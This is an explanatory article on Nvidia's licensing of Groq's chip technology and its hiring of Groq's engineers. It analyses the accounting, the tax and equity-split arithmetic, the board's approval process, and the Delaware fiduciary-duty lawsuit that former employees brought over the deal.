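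How much of the LP30 existed before the deal matters to the lawsuit. Nvidia unveiled the chip in March 2026, less than three months after the Christmas Eve deal. Designing a new chip normally takes years, and Techzine reasonably assumed that most of the development came before the deal. Tom's Hardware thinks the LP30 is probably the next-generation chip that Groq put on its roadmap in August 2023, for production by Samsung. Samsung was already moving from samples to commercial production when Nvidia presented the chip, and Nvidia said the rack was in full production by late August.

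So Nvidia seems to have received a nearly finished product, the LP30, along with the general method. This is consistent with Nvidia's statement that it bought none of Groq's existing products, because the LP30 was not yet on sale.

### The license and the people

Groq (2025) announced that Ross, Madra and other team members would join Nvidia "as part of this agreement" and would "help advance and scale the licensed technology". This wording would make it hard for Groq's directors to argue that the license and the departures were separate events, though they can still argue that every engineer was free to turn Nvidia down.

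The announcement did not cover how long the license would last, whether it would include Groq's later improvements, or whether Groq could use Nvidia's improvements. The last term may become important because Nvidia already plans to follow the LP30 with the LP35 and LP40. If Groq has no rights in those designs, the technology it owns will fall further behind Nvidia's version with each generation.

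Nvidia also obtained a release that allowed it to recruit Groq's workforce, according to the summary of the complaint in National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq's "It's Really Not a Merger" Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit* (2026). This release resembles the promise not to sue that Microsoft bought from Inflection. California, where Groq had its headquarters, generally does not enforce an employee's promise not to work for a competitor, so Nvidia could probably have hired some of the engineers without Groq's consent. Hiring nearly all of them at once and putting them to work on the same chip would have been much riskier without that consent.

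The release somewhat weakens the argument that Groq had nothing to sell when it came to its staff. Although Groq did not own its engineers, it owned whatever claims it gave up, and the board had to decide what those claims were worth.

The chip analyst Ian Cutress wrote on the night of the announcement that "almost everyone of note" at Groq was leaving, and in his headline he described the deal as a license plus people (Cutress, 2025). Igor Arsovski, Groq's chief architect, was one of those who left. In August 2026, as Nvidia's vice president of hardware, he presented the LPX at Hot Chips, an annual chip design conference, and called the occasion "a pinch me moment for the Groq team".

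The plaintiffs say Nvidia hired "nearly all" of Groq's engineers, as many as 200. Axios reported in December 2025 that about 90% of all employees were said to be joining Nvidia. Both figures could be right, because the first counts only engineers. If no one else joined, Groq would have had only about 220 employees. A personal blog post, *Nvidia Groq Update*, gives the one estimate of how many stayed behind, 50 to 70 people. If that estimate and Axios's percentage are both right, Groq had 500 to 700 employees, and 450 to 630 of them moved to Nvidia.

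The most likely explanation is that the plaintiffs were counting only engineers, or only those who could develop the LPU, while Axios's sources were counting all employees. Axios was also reporting what people expected a few days after the announcement, and some employees may have changed their minds. Nvidia has said only that it hired "certain Groq employees". The claim that Nvidia took over the chip business depends much more on the share of chip engineers who joined it than on the total, and no published account disputes that most of those engineers did.

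Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told staff in an email that CNBC obtained that "we are not acquiring Groq as a company". This was accurate as a statement about shares and legal ownership. It is also compatible with the plaintiffs' account, since they accept that Groq survived the deal as a company and object to what Nvidia took from it.

### How Nvidia recorded the deal in its accounts

Nvidia's accounts are the best public evidence of how it understood the deal. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), for the year that ended on January 25, 2026, records $14.4 billion of goodwill from Groq and $2.5 billion of developed technology. Nvidia said it had purchased no customer contracts, existing products or equity. The two amounts total $16.9 billion, just under the $17 billion fee. The difference is interest, because Nvidia recorded the last $4 billion, which it still owed, at $3.92 billion,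 according to figures in a later quarterly filing (Nvidia (2026)).

A company that buys a business records the assets it can identify, such as machines or patents, at fair value, and records the rest of the price as goodwill. For example, someone who pays $1 million for a restaurant whose kitchen, lease and name are worth $400,000 records $600,000 of goodwill. Goodwill includes the value of a trained staff, because American accounting rules do not allow the buyer of a business to list its workforce as a separate asset.

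An ordinary license would not have produced any goodwill. Nvidia reports patents and licensed technology separately, and that category totaled $528 million in January 2026, far too little to include the $2.5 billion of technology from Groq. That technology must therefore be among the $5.7 billion of intangible assets that Nvidia labels "acquisition-related".

A company records goodwill only when it acquires a business, which need not be a whole company or involve any shares. Nvidia first checks whether substantially all of the value lies in a single asset or a group of similar ones. If so, it treats the deal as a purchase of assets, not a business. Groq's technology made up only about 15% of the total, so the deal was not classified as an asset purchase under this test. When a purchase brings in no existing sales, the accounting rules also require an organized workforce that can turn the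 purchased technology into products. Nvidia did not explain its reasoning in the note on Groq, but it presumably concluded that the engineers met this condition.

Nvidia's accounting for the deal helps the plaintiffs. Nvidia told investors that the goodwill was "primarily attributable to the workforce and future development of the licensed technology". A director who described the deal as a license with some incidental hiring would have to explain why Nvidia accounted for it so differently.

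Even so, 85% goodwill does not establish that Groq sold itself under corporate law. The accounting depends on what the buyer received, while Section 271 concerns what share of its assets the seller gave up. If a company sells one of its ten divisions, the buyer will usually record the purchase of a business, but the seller's stockholders will usually have no vote.

The percentage is also a poor guide to what the engineers were worth. Nvidia valued the technology at what it would cost to recreate, which may be far less than the technology can earn for Nvidia, which already supplies most large data centers. Nvidia recorded the rest of the price as goodwill. Tom's Hardware concluded from the figures that Nvidia valued the design team and future development much more than the design itself. That may be right, but the goodwill could equally include what Nvidia paid to reach the market sooner or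 to no longer compete with Groq.

The accounts also partly support the defendants against the plaintiffs' complaint about the $3 billion in Nvidia stock. The $16.9 billion excludes the employees' stock, so all of the goodwill comes from the license fee, which Nvidia owed to Groq. This suggests that Nvidia paid the company itself for much of the value of the workforce. The defendants can argue that all stockholders were entitled to share in that payment. The plaintiffs can reply that the fee should have been larger, which cannot be determined from the accounts.

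### What Groq kept

Groq kept its patents and chip designs, its cloud service GroqCloud, its data centers, its customer contracts and the right to license its technology to others. It also had the cash from the license, most of which later went to stockholders. GroqCloud was a real business before the deal. *Nvidia Groq Update* reports that Saudi Arabia committed $1.5 billion in February 2025 to expanding Groq's data center in Dammam. The same post says that Groq was left with no intellectual property, but Groq still owned its patents and chip designs.

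The plaintiffs say the deal left Groq with cash, liabilities and hardly any semiconductor business. Globes' *עובדי החברה שנמכרה לאנבידיה במיליארדים* reports a stronger version of their position, that Groq had no other significant asset once most of the engineers and managers had moved.

It is harder to determine whether the right to license others was worth much. A chipmaker with its own engineers might have paid for Groq's patents and designs, and Nvidia's competitors wanted this type of chip. In July 2026 Cerebras agreed to combine its chips with GPUs from Advanced Micro Devices, dividing the work as Nvidia does with the LPX. But Advanced Micro Devices got a partner with a complete product and a team to support it. A company that licensed Groq's technology would have received an older design without that support, and would have had to compete with Nvidia's improved version.

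According to the complaint, Groq contacted 36 parties in search of other buyers after the license was in place, and none made a compelling offer for what remained. If accurate, this suggests the remaining rights had little market value. It is not conclusive, because a buyer of the whole company would also have taken on Groq's liabilities, and a company that wanted only to license the technology might not have been among the 36. None of the press accounts of the lawsuit mentions a second licensee.

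Groq's conduct since then also suggests that the technology was of limited use to it without the engineers. The Financial Times, quoted by Tom's Hardware, reported that Groq has "pivoted entirely to AI cloud computing, dropping its chip design efforts". In August 2026 Groq joined Nvidia's program for cloud partners and said it would be among the first to deploy the Groq 3 LPX, together with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. It is thus becoming a customer for chips based on its own technology. Groq apparently earns nothing extra when Nvidia sells these chips, since Nvidia lists only fixed sums as the price of the deal.

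The cloud business is growing. Groq says it operates 13 data centers and expects to expand from 54 megawatts of capacity to more than 200 in 2027. It also says its team is the only one that has run LPUs in production on a large scale. Nvidia's other cloud customers lack that selling point for now, but Groq will lose it as they install their own racks. Nvidia says Nebius, another cloud company, was the first to adopt the LPX.

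Investors valued this business at $3.5 billion in August, including the money they had just put in, which complicates both sides' arguments. The plaintiffs say that Nvidia left nothing significant behind, but also that Groq paid minority stockholders too little for their interest in what was left. The defendants may have to argue that Groq kept a substantial business in December, but that it was worth very little when they bought out the minority a few months later. The plaintiffs' positions are probably easier to reconcile, because a business worth billions can still be a small part of what a company used to have, and the August valuation was only about a fifth of the license fee.

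## How the $20 billion was divided and taxed

Groq's ordinary stockholders could share in what remained of the $17 billion license fee after tax, but not in the $3 billion in restricted stock units (RSUs) that Nvidia gave to the Groq employees it hired. Serebrin and Rubin say that structuring the deal as a license led to roughly $3.5 billion in avoidable tax, and that some of the RSUs were really payment for the company.

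The RSU pool also explains why press reports disagree about the size of the deal. Reuters put it at roughly $17 billion and other outlets closer to $20 billion, according to The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal*. The higher figure came from Alex Davis, head of the Groq investor Disruptive, who gave it to CNBC on the day of the announcement (SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025)). Disruptive is one of the four funds that the plaintiffs tie to Groq's board. The plaintiffs could cite Davis's figure as a sign that people close to the board counted employees' stock as part of the price, but this would be weak evidence because headline figures for ordinary acquisitions often include employee stock too.

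### When the money arrived

Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and agreed to pay another $4 billion, including interest, within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*, which drew on the company's annual report. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the three months to April 26 lists no further payment to Groq. By July 26, Nvidia had paid another $2.94 billion and still owed $986 million. Nvidia records the interest separately, so the two later installments were probably $3 billion and $1 billion.

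Axios reported in December 2025 that Groq would pay most of its stockholders in installments too, at about the same times.

| When | Nvidia's payment to Groq | Share of the license fee | Share of the payout to Groq's stockholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing, December 2025 | $13 billion | 76% | About 85% |
| Middle of 2026 | About $3 billion | 18% | 10% |
| End of 2026 | About $1 billion | 6% | About 5% |

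The dates and percentages suggest that Groq planned to pass the money on as it came in, but not all of it. The first 85% of the full $17 billion would have been $14.45 billion, more than the $13 billion Nvidia had paid by then. Groq could pay 85% up front only if the total was no more than about $15.3 billion, or slightly more if it used some of its own cash. So the schedule left room for a large tax bill.

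Groq cashed out its minority stockholders before August, while Nvidia still owed the last installment. A fair price for their shares would have included their part of that money.

### What each group received

The table sets out the payout terms by group, as people close to the deal described them to Axios.

| Group | Vested shares | Unvested shares |
|---|---|---|
| Most employees who moved to Nvidia | Cash | Nvidia stock that vests over time, at the $20 billion valuation |
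| About 50 of the employees who moved | Cash | Cash, without waiting |
| Employees who stayed at Groq | Cash | A package that includes a financial interest in the continuing company |
| Investors and former employees | Installments "tied to the $20 billion valuation" | Usually none |

Axios reported that Groq would also drop the one-year vesting "cliff" for recent hires, whether they left or stayed. Startup equity usually vests over four years, with nothing in the first year, a quarter at the end of it, and the rest monthly. Someone who joined Groq eight months before the deal with 48,000 options would normally have had none vested. Without the cliff, 8,000 would have vested.

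The plaintiffs describe a less generous outcome. According to the National Law Review's summary, they say that insiders received accelerated equity while rank-and-file employees had their options cancelled. Globes reports that the acceleration benefited selected managers. These insiders are probably among the 50 or so people in Axios's account, but no outlet has published their names. If most of the 50 were engineers whom Nvidia badly wanted, the acceleration would look more like recruitment than favoritism.

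It is harder to tell who lost options. Employees who moved may have exchanged their Groq options for Nvidia stock and lost little or nothing. Employees who stayed may have exchanged theirs for the package that Axios mentioned, whose value depended on a company that had just lost its founder. Some employees may have received nothing. The allegation is serious for that last group, but for the others the dispute would be about whether the exchange was fair.

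Serebrin and Rubin had left Groq before the deal, so they probably had no unvested options to lose. The cancellations may have helped them financially, because fewer people shared the license fee. The cancelled options are therefore more useful to the plaintiffs as evidence that the board treated people unequally than as a basis for damages. Acceleration would have reduced their share of the fee if Groq paid for it. If the accelerated shares made up 1% of the company, for example, everyone else would have received about $134 million less of the after-tax fee.

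### Whether stockholders received the $20 billion price

The phrase "tied to the $20 billion valuation" seems to conflict with the complaint, because if every share received its part of the $20 billion, the RSU pool cost other stockholders nothing.

The $3 billion pool of Nvidia stock could have been a substitute for Groq shares that the employees who moved to Nvidia were already due to receive. If their unvested shares made up 15% of Groq, the pool would have replaced them at the same price per share that the $17 billion fee paid for the other 85% of the company.

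But 15% seems too high. Investors had put about $3.3 billion into Groq and presumably owned most of it. Many long-serving employees would have had mostly vested shares, and about 50 people received cash for their unvested shares instead of Nvidia stock. If the true figure was 5%, only $1 billion of the pool replaced Groq shares and the other $2 billion was new money for the employees.

Tax makes it even less likely that stockholders received the full price. Paying 85% of them at a $20 billion valuation would have used up the entire license fee, and the $750 million Groq had raised in September would not have covered a tax bill of around $3 billion. Either stockholders received less than the full price or the tax was much lower than the plaintiffs say. The most likely explanation is that Groq started from the $20 billion figure and subtracted tax and other costs, which would be consistent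 with both Axios's wording and the plaintiffs' complaint.

### How the double tax works

An American corporation pays tax on its income, and its stockholders pay tax again when it distributes what is left. A license fee is income to the corporation, so both taxes apply. If a buyer purchases the company's shares instead, the money goes directly to the stockholders, and only they pay tax, on their gains. Tax law normally treats a cash merger like a purchase of shares.

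The plaintiffs object that the $17 billion fee became taxable income for Groq only because Nvidia did not buy the company, according to Antena 3's *Nvidia, în centrul unui proces*, which summarizes the Financial Times report. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the tax on $17 billion would be $3.57 billion. The complaint puts it at roughly $3.5 billion, so the plaintiffs seem to have calculated the tax on the whole fee with hardly any deductions.

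The table uses the example of a stockholder who owned 0.01% of Groq. The last column subtracts tax at 23.8%, the top federal rate on long-term gains and most dividends, assuming the whole payment is profit.

| Case | Total shared | Payment for 0.01% | After personal tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stockholders share $20 billion | $20 billion | $2,000,000 | $1,524,000 |
| All stockholders share $17 billion | $17 billion | $1,700,000 | $1,295,000 |
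| All stockholders share $17 billion after corporate tax | $13.43 billion | $1,343,000 | $1,023,000 |

Before personal tax, the gap between the best and worst cases is $657,000, of which $300,000 comes from the RSU pool and $357,000 from corporate tax. The tax complaint is therefore potentially worth slightly more than the better-known one about the engineers' stock. The two layers of tax together take about 40% of the stockholder's part of the fee, compared with about 24% in a sale of shares.

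Even the worst case is well above Groq's last valuation of $6.9 billion in September 2025, when the same stake was worth $690,000 on paper. The $20 billion total was 2.9 times that valuation, and the fee after corporate tax was 1.9 times. Former employees may have done better than these ratios suggest, because the valuation priced every share like the newest preferred stock, and common stock is usually worth less. They also still owned part of the remaining company until the cash-out.

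### What the example leaves out

Groq's past losses would reduce the tax. If the company had lost all $3.3 billion that investors put in and could deduct all of it, its taxable income would fall to $13.7 billion and the tax to $2.88 billion, about $700 million less than in the example. Federal law generally lets losses from 2018 onward offset no more than 80% of a year's income, but that limit would not matter with income this large. Rules that restrict the use of losses after big changes in ownership might matter. Cash that Groq paid employees for their options would usually also be deductible.

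State tax would raise the bill. California's corporate rate is 8.84%, but it applies only to the portion of a company's income that the state attributes to business there. Without knowing that portion, it is hard to say whether state tax outweighed the deductions.

The example also assumes that preferred and common stockholders shared equally, which is reasonable for the distribution itself, but preferred investors may still have had an advantage in what remained of Groq. Standard venture capital charters treat an exclusive license of substantially all the assets as a sale of the company, which satisfies the preferred investors' claim to be repaid first. The charters normally don't mention non-exclusive licenses, so if Groq's followed the standard form, preferred investors could have taken their share of the license fee and kept their priority in the continuing business.

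Some early employees may have lost a personal tax benefit too. Federal law can exempt at least $10 million of gain on shares that a company issued while it was small, if the owner held them for more than five years. The exemption covers a sale of shares but not an ordinary dividend. An early engineer who qualified could have sold the 0.01% stake without owing federal tax. Groq's payments might also have qualified if the company carried them out in a way that counted as paying in exchange for shares.

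### Whether the license really cost stockholders $3.5 billion

In their figure, the plaintiffs assume that Nvidia would have paid $17 billion to buy Groq's shares. Nvidia might have paid less, because the license probably gave it a tax benefit that buying the shares would not have.

A company that buys another company's shares normally can't deduct the price. If it buys goodwill, know-how and licenses as part of a business, it can deduct their cost evenly over 15 years. If it buys a license on its own, it usually deducts the cost over the license's useful life. In its financial accounts, Nvidia treated the deal as the purchase of a business, but tax law has its own test, so applying the 15-year period here is an assumption.

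Under that assumption, Nvidia deducts about $1.13 billion a year and saves $238 million a year in tax. Over 15 years the savings add up to $3.57 billion, the same amount that Groq would have paid up front. Because Nvidia's savings are spread over that period, they are worth about $2 billion today at a discount rate of 8% a year.

A buyer willing to pay $17 billion with that benefit should be willing to pay about $15 billion without it. Stockholders would then have received $15 billion from a sale of shares, compared with $13.43 billion from the license. So the structure would have cost them about $1.5 billion, or roughly $150,000 for the holder of 0.01%, which is less than half of what the plaintiffs allege.

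This estimate depends on how the two sides bargained. A seller that faces extra tax often asks the buyer for a higher price to cover it. If Groq did so, the $17 billion may already include some compensation. If Groq's negotiators never raised the subject, Nvidia may have kept the whole benefit. To leave stockholders with $17 billion after a 21% tax, Nvidia would have had to pay about $21.5 billion.

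The license also removed the risk that regulators would block a sale. Suppose Groq would have been worth its September valuation of $6.9 billion if a sale had failed. A $17 billion offer for the shares would then have needed about a 65% chance of closing to be worth as much as a certain $13.43 billion, and a $15 billion offer would have needed about an 81% chance. The required chance would be higher if Groq lost customers and engineers during a long review, which might easily have left it worth less than $6.9 billion. It would be lower if Nvidia had agreed to pay a large fee if the deal failed.

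After Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm failed, a board could reasonably have doubted that the chance was as high as 81%, or even 65%. This seems to be the defendants' best answer to the tax claim. It would be much more convincing if the directors had made such a comparison at the time than if their lawyers had worked it out afterward.

The board's investors also had no obvious reason to waste money on tax. Corporate tax reduced every stockholder's payment in the same proportion, so the affiliated funds had as much reason to avoid it as Serebrin and Rubin did. The plaintiffs answer that the funds received other benefits, including warrants and rights to take part in later financing. Ross and Madra were in a different position, because any Nvidia stock they received never passed through Groq and was not taxed there.

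### The dispute over the $3 billion in Nvidia stock

The plaintiffs argue that at least some of the RSUs paid for a working engineering organization, which Groq had spent years and billions of dollars building. An engineer's future work belongs to the engineer, but a team that already knows how to design, program and repair a particular chip is worth more than the same people hired one by one. The plaintiffs say this extra value belonged to Groq.

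The engineers also allege that Ross and other top employees could accept a lower price for their Groq stock, or "take a discount on those shares," because Nvidia was paying them separately for following the technology there, according to Tom's Hardware.

Many of them would have gained from that. If the negotiators had moved $3 billion from the license fee to the RSU pool, an engineer with 0.1% of Groq would have lost about $2.4 million as a stockholder, after corporate tax. If the same engineer received 1% of the pool, they would have gained $30 million in Nvidia stock. Former employees such as Serebrin and Rubin would have borne the loss without any gain. Anyone whose share of the pool was larger than their share of Groq would have benefited from a bigger pool, at the same total cost to Nvidia.

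Stockholders could have lost at most about $2.37 billion in this way, because Groq would have owed tax on the $3 billion pool if Nvidia had added all of it to the license fee. The holder of 0.01% would have lost at most about $237,000, not the $300,000 in the simple comparison.

According to the National Law Review, the columnist Matt Levine objects that executives and key employees often get extra pay in a conventional acquisition, and that the split between $17 billion and $3 billion looks comparable.

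The proportions closely match those of Facebook's 2014 agreement to buy the messaging company WhatsApp. Facebook offered about $16 billion for the company and another $3 billion in RSUs for the founders and employees, to vest over four years. The RSUs were 16% of that total, compared with 15% for Groq. *Nvidia postQ* (Kyal, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the AI platform Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. That deal also includes separate stock for the employees who join Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware, which calls the split similar. It is an outright purchase and was still waiting for approval in early October.

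In its reply in the National Law Review, Mogin Law agrees that paying employees to join a buyer is not suspicious in itself, but says the complaint alleges much more, including conflicted negotiators, no search for other buyers before signing, avoidable tax and an unfair cash-out. This is a fair defense of the lawsuit as a whole, but it doesn't really answer Levine on the $3 billion, because the RSUs could still be ordinary pay even if all of those allegations were true.

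In an ordinary merger, stockholders usually learn what the executives will receive before voting on the price. They can reject a deal that seems to pay the executives too much and the stockholders too little. Groq's stockholders had no such chance before closing. That makes the size of the pool more suspicious than it would be in a merger, but it doesn't prove that the pool was too large.

### Evidence that would separate pay from purchase price

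The vesting terms matter most. If the RSUs vest over about four years and employees lose them when they leave, they look like pay for future work. If employees keep them after leaving, or if most vest within a few months, they look more like payment for something Nvidia has already received. Axios reported that the Nvidia stock would vest on a schedule but did not give its length.

Nvidia's accounts favor the defendants on this point. When a buyer replaces a target's stock awards, accounting rules count the part that employees had already earned as part of the purchase price. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* records only $28 million of such awards from all acquisitions in the year of the Groq deal. Its quarterly filing for April 2026 shows that $22 million of this dated from early 2025, before the deal. At most $6 million can relate to Groq, so Nvidia evidently treated almost the entire $3 billion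 as pay for future work.

That classification is Nvidia's, however, and the plaintiffs' complaint is about Groq's side of the deal. Nvidia could correctly record the RSUs as pay even if Groq's executives had obtained them by accepting a smaller license fee. The accounts also don't show whether Nvidia paid more than it needed to.

A court could judge that by comparing the awards with what Nvidia and its competitors paid engineers of similar skill. The average award was $15 million if 200 people shared the pool, or between $4.8 million and $6.7 million if the 450 to 630 employees implied by the higher estimates shared it. The pool equaled nearly half of the stock pay Nvidia recorded for its entire workforce that year, or about an eighth if spread over four years. Companies were offering leading AI researchers very large packages in 2025, so $15 million is not clearly excessive for a senior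 chip architect, though it would be harder to explain for an average engineer.

The average may also be misleading, because one person could have received a large part of the pool. Antena 3 reports that the employees who shared in it included Ross, Groq's chief executive and a member of its board. No outlet has reported how much he received.

If Nvidia divided the stock among employees according to their roles and expected work, Levine's comparison with retention pay would hold up well. If it divided the stock according to how many Groq shares each person owned, the awards would look like a second payment for those shares. Axios's account falls between the two, describing the Nvidia stock as a replacement for unvested Groq shares. Those unvested shares were pay that employees had yet to earn, so replacing them at the $20 billion valuation would be normal in an acquisition. Any stock beyond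 that amount would need another explanation, and the two companies' records should show how much there was.

The strength of the plaintiffs' claim to the $3 billion also depends partly on who proposed the split and when. If Nvidia set the license fee first and later decided what it needed to pay to hire the engineers, a smaller pool might simply have saved Nvidia money. If Nvidia offered $20 billion in total and let Groq's executives decide how much would go to employees, all the money in the pool could have gone to the company instead. The claim would be much stronger in that case, especially if the people who chose the split also gained from it.

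## How Groq's board approved the deal

Groq's directors had about three weeks to decide on Nvidia's offer. Serebrin and Rubin say the board used none of the usual safeguards against a low price or a self-interested negotiator. A quick decision does not by itself violate Delaware law, so their claim depends more on how many directors stood to gain personally, what Ross told the others, and whether the price was fair anyway.

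### Three weeks from the first call to the money

The deal grew out of an order for chips. Groq had been running LPUs and Nvidia's GPUs together, and Ross asked Jensen Huang to sell it about 100,000 GPUs. Huang called back three days later, according to *We Almost Didn’t Do It* (Liu, 2026), a Forbes article that draws on an interview with Ross. Ross expected to talk about the order, but Huang said, "We should probably move really fast." Ross told the podcaster David Senra in *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* (2026) that the idea first came up about three weeks before the money was in the bank.

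Chamath Palihapitiya, the head of Social Capital, has described a similarly rushed process. Podcast Digest's *What You Can Learn From Our $20B Deal*, which summarizes his account, dates the terms to around December 17 and quotes a promise of $13 billion "in the account on Tuesday", presumably December 23. If these second-hand dates are right, the two sides agreed on terms in about two weeks and finished the contracts about a week later.

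Alex Davis of Disruptive said Groq was not seeking a sale, according to Outlook Business' *What Nvidia-Groq $20Bn Deal Means*. That would explain why the board had no list of other buyers ready. But a company that does not need to sell can ask for more time or money, and it is not publicly known whether Groq's directors asked for either.

### What Ross and Madra stood to gain

The plaintiffs allege that Ross and Madra negotiated for Groq while discussing their own jobs and pay at Nvidia and, according to Globes, that both had job offers during the talks. A negotiator who hopes to work for the buyer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even though they should be pushing for the highest price. If Nvidia had a fixed total in mind, more stock for the employees would also have meant a smaller license fee.

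Ross's large stake in Groq, which Liu estimates at 9%, reduces this second conflict. If Nvidia had moved $1 billion from the license fee to the employees' stock pool, Groq's stockholders would have lost $790 million after corporate tax, including $71 million for Ross. Ross would therefore have gained from the move only if he received more than about 7.1% of the pool, or $213 million of the full $3 billion. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because personal tax is usually heavier on employee stock than on shares held for years.

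Liu thinks Ross probably received an outsized share of the pool, but the amount is not public. Ross told Senra that Groq had about 450 employees, fewer than the 500 to 700 that other reports imply. If 90% of them moved and split the pool, the average award was about $7.4 million. Ross would then have needed nearly 29 times the average to come out ahead.

Executives who owned less of Groq could have gained more easily. Someone with 1% of the company would have broken even with about $24 million from the pool. Madra's stake is not public. Ross told Liu that he had doubted the deal would work until Madra persuaded him, so Madra's job talks could be as important to the case as Ross's.

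### What the affiliated funds received

According to the National Law Review, the complaint alleges that the affiliated funds received financing rights, warrants, continued control and seats in the new Groq LLC. A warrant is a right to buy shares from a company at a fixed price. Financing rights let an investor take part in later funding rounds, and Globes reports that the funds could allegedly do so on preferential terms.

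These benefits may not have been enough to make the funds accept a low license fee. Liu estimates that Social Capital's stake was similar to Ross's, so its share of the fee after corporate tax would have been about $1.2 billion. At Groq LLC's August valuation of $3.5 billion, a warrant for 1% of the company would have been worth at most $35 million, about 3% of that amount. Control of the whole remaining business would have been more attractive, especially to a fund that expected to buy out other stockholders cheaply.

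It also matters when the funds arranged these benefits. If they had agreed on their place in the future company before the board approved the license, they had a reason to prefer a deal that kept a company operating. If they agreed on it months later, the benefits are more relevant to the cash-out. Some of the financing rights may predate the deal, because venture investors often obtain such rights when they first invest.

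A director who is also a partner in a fund owes loyalty to both the fund and the company, and Delaware judges have let several claims against such directors proceed. In the Get Together case, also before Vice Chancellor Will, representatives of the three venture firms held half of the six board seats, according to Reynolds.

The sale of the robotaxi startup Zoox to Amazon is a closer comparison. The Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *James Wei v. Jesse Levinson* describes one director who was a partner at a fund with preferred stock and another who controlled funds with $100 million in convertible notes, debt that can turn into stock. In June 2025, the judge found that common stockholders had adequately alleged that more than half of the directors had breached their duties, according to *Judge Allows Shareholder Claims That Directors Breached Duty To Continue* (Mealey's, 2025).

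Investors who hold preferred stock or debt can have a reason to accept a price that leaves little for common stockholders. Groq's license fee was large enough to reduce that risk, so the plaintiffs must rely on the funds' separate benefits to show a serious conflict.

### The steps the board allegedly skipped

According to the complaint, the deal lacked four safeguards. The first is an independent committee of directors with no personal stake in the deal, who negotiate or oversee the talks. The second is a fairness opinion, a letter from a financial adviser, usually an investment bank, stating that the price is fair. The other two are an auction, in which the company invites several buyers to bid, and a market check, a less formal test of whether anyone would pay more.

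Delaware law does not require all of these steps for every sale. In 2007 the chemical company Lyondell agreed to a sale worth about $13 billion in less than a week, without approaching other buyers. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for its directors in 2009, distinguishing a flawed effort to get the best price from knowingly making no effort. Groq's directors could cite that decision, but ten of Lyondell's eleven directors were independent, a bank had told them the price was fair, and stockholders voted on the deal before it closed.

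The sale of the drug company Paratek followed a more thorough process. EIN Presswire's *Delaware Court Applies Corwin to Dismiss Fiduciary Duty Claims* describes the sale and the November 2025 decision in the case over it, *DrugCrafters v. Loh*.

| Step | Paratek | Groq, according to the complaint and Ross |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | About two years from exploring its options to signing | About three weeks |
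| Other buyers | The company and its bank contacted 18 parties; 11 showed interest and three made preliminary proposals | No market check before signing |
| Oversight | A committee of three outside directors | No independent committee |
| Financial advice | The investment bank Moelis helped run the search | No fairness opinion |
| Stockholder vote | Before closing | None before closing |

The Paratek plaintiffs accused executives of steering the sale toward buyers who would keep employing them, much as Serebrin and Rubin accuse Ross and Madra. Vice Chancellor Paul Fioravanti assumed that the executives had conflicts of interest. He still dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the executives withheld important information from the board, or that stockholders voted without the facts they needed.

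Paratek is a demanding comparison for Groq because it was a public company that had started looking for a solution to its financial problems two years earlier, while Nvidia approached Groq unexpectedly. A full auction would have taken months, and Nvidia might have lost interest. But a board can appoint a committee at a single meeting, and a bank can often prepare a fairness opinion within a few weeks. The rush is therefore a better excuse for skipping an auction than for skipping the other safeguards.

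Groq also had no time to receive a better offer between signing and closing. In an ordinary merger, that period lasts weeks or months, and the board can usually accept a higher bid during it. According to the complaint, the Nvidia deal closed the day it was announced, and Groq looked for other bidders only afterward.

### How a judge chooses the standard of review

A Delaware judge first decides how closely to examine the board's decision, and that choice often determines who wins. The table lists the three standards of review in order of strictness.

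| Standard | When it applies | What each side must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | To most board decisions, unless the plaintiffs rebut the presumption in the board's favor | The plaintiffs must show disloyalty, bad faith or gross negligence |
| Enhanced scrutiny (Revlon) | When a board sells control of the company or breaks it up | The directors must show that they were adequately informed and acted reasonably to get the best value available |
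| Entire fairness | When a disinterested majority did not approve the deal, a conflicted controlling stockholder took part, or a conflicted insider deceived the board | The defendants must show that the process and the price were fair |

The judge starts with the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith. In *Rostov v. Alcon Research*, decided in June 2026, a stockholder complained that a biotech company had abandoned plans to list its shares. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick dismissed the claims, holding that a stockholder's disagreement with the board does not by itself overcome that presumption, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026) explains. Serebrin and Rubin would therefore probably lose if they could show only that a longer negotiation might have produced a better price.

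The next question is whether the board was selling the company. In *Revlon* (1986), the cosmetics company's directors had favored one bidder by promising it valuable divisions. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once a breakup was inevitable, the directors' job was to get the best price for stockholders. Courts later applied the same approach to sales of control, including ordinary cash sales of a company.

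Groq's directors can argue that Nvidia bought no shares or control, and that stockholders kept their interest in a business that was still operating. The plaintiffs can reply that stockholders had only one chance to be paid for Groq's chip business. Once Nvidia had the technology and the engineers, it had little reason to pay a premium for the company later. According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs concede that "no Delaware decision has directly answered the question this case raises". Their argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on whether the license covered nearly all of Groq's value.

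The plaintiffs most need the third standard, entire fairness. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). The Signal Companies owned just over half of UOP and bought out the other stockholders for $21 a share. Two directors of both companies had used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. The study, which UOP's independent directors never saw, concluded that buying the shares would be a good investment for Signal at any price up to $24.

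The Delaware Supreme Court held that the defendants had to prove that the deal was entirely fair and divided the test into two parts. Fair dealing covers when and why the deal began, its structure, the negotiations, what the directors knew, and how directors and stockholders approved it. Fair price covers the company's assets, earnings, prospects and anything else that affects the value of its stock. The judge considers both parts together, so a good price can partly make up for a poor process, and secrecy can cast doubt on a price that looks reasonable.

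Whether this standard applies could depend on how many directors had conflicts. If each of the four affiliated funds had one director on Groq's board, and those four and Ross all had conflicts, a board of ten or fewer would have had no disinterested majority. If the judge considered the funds' directors disinterested, Ross's conflict alone would not be enough for the standard to apply.

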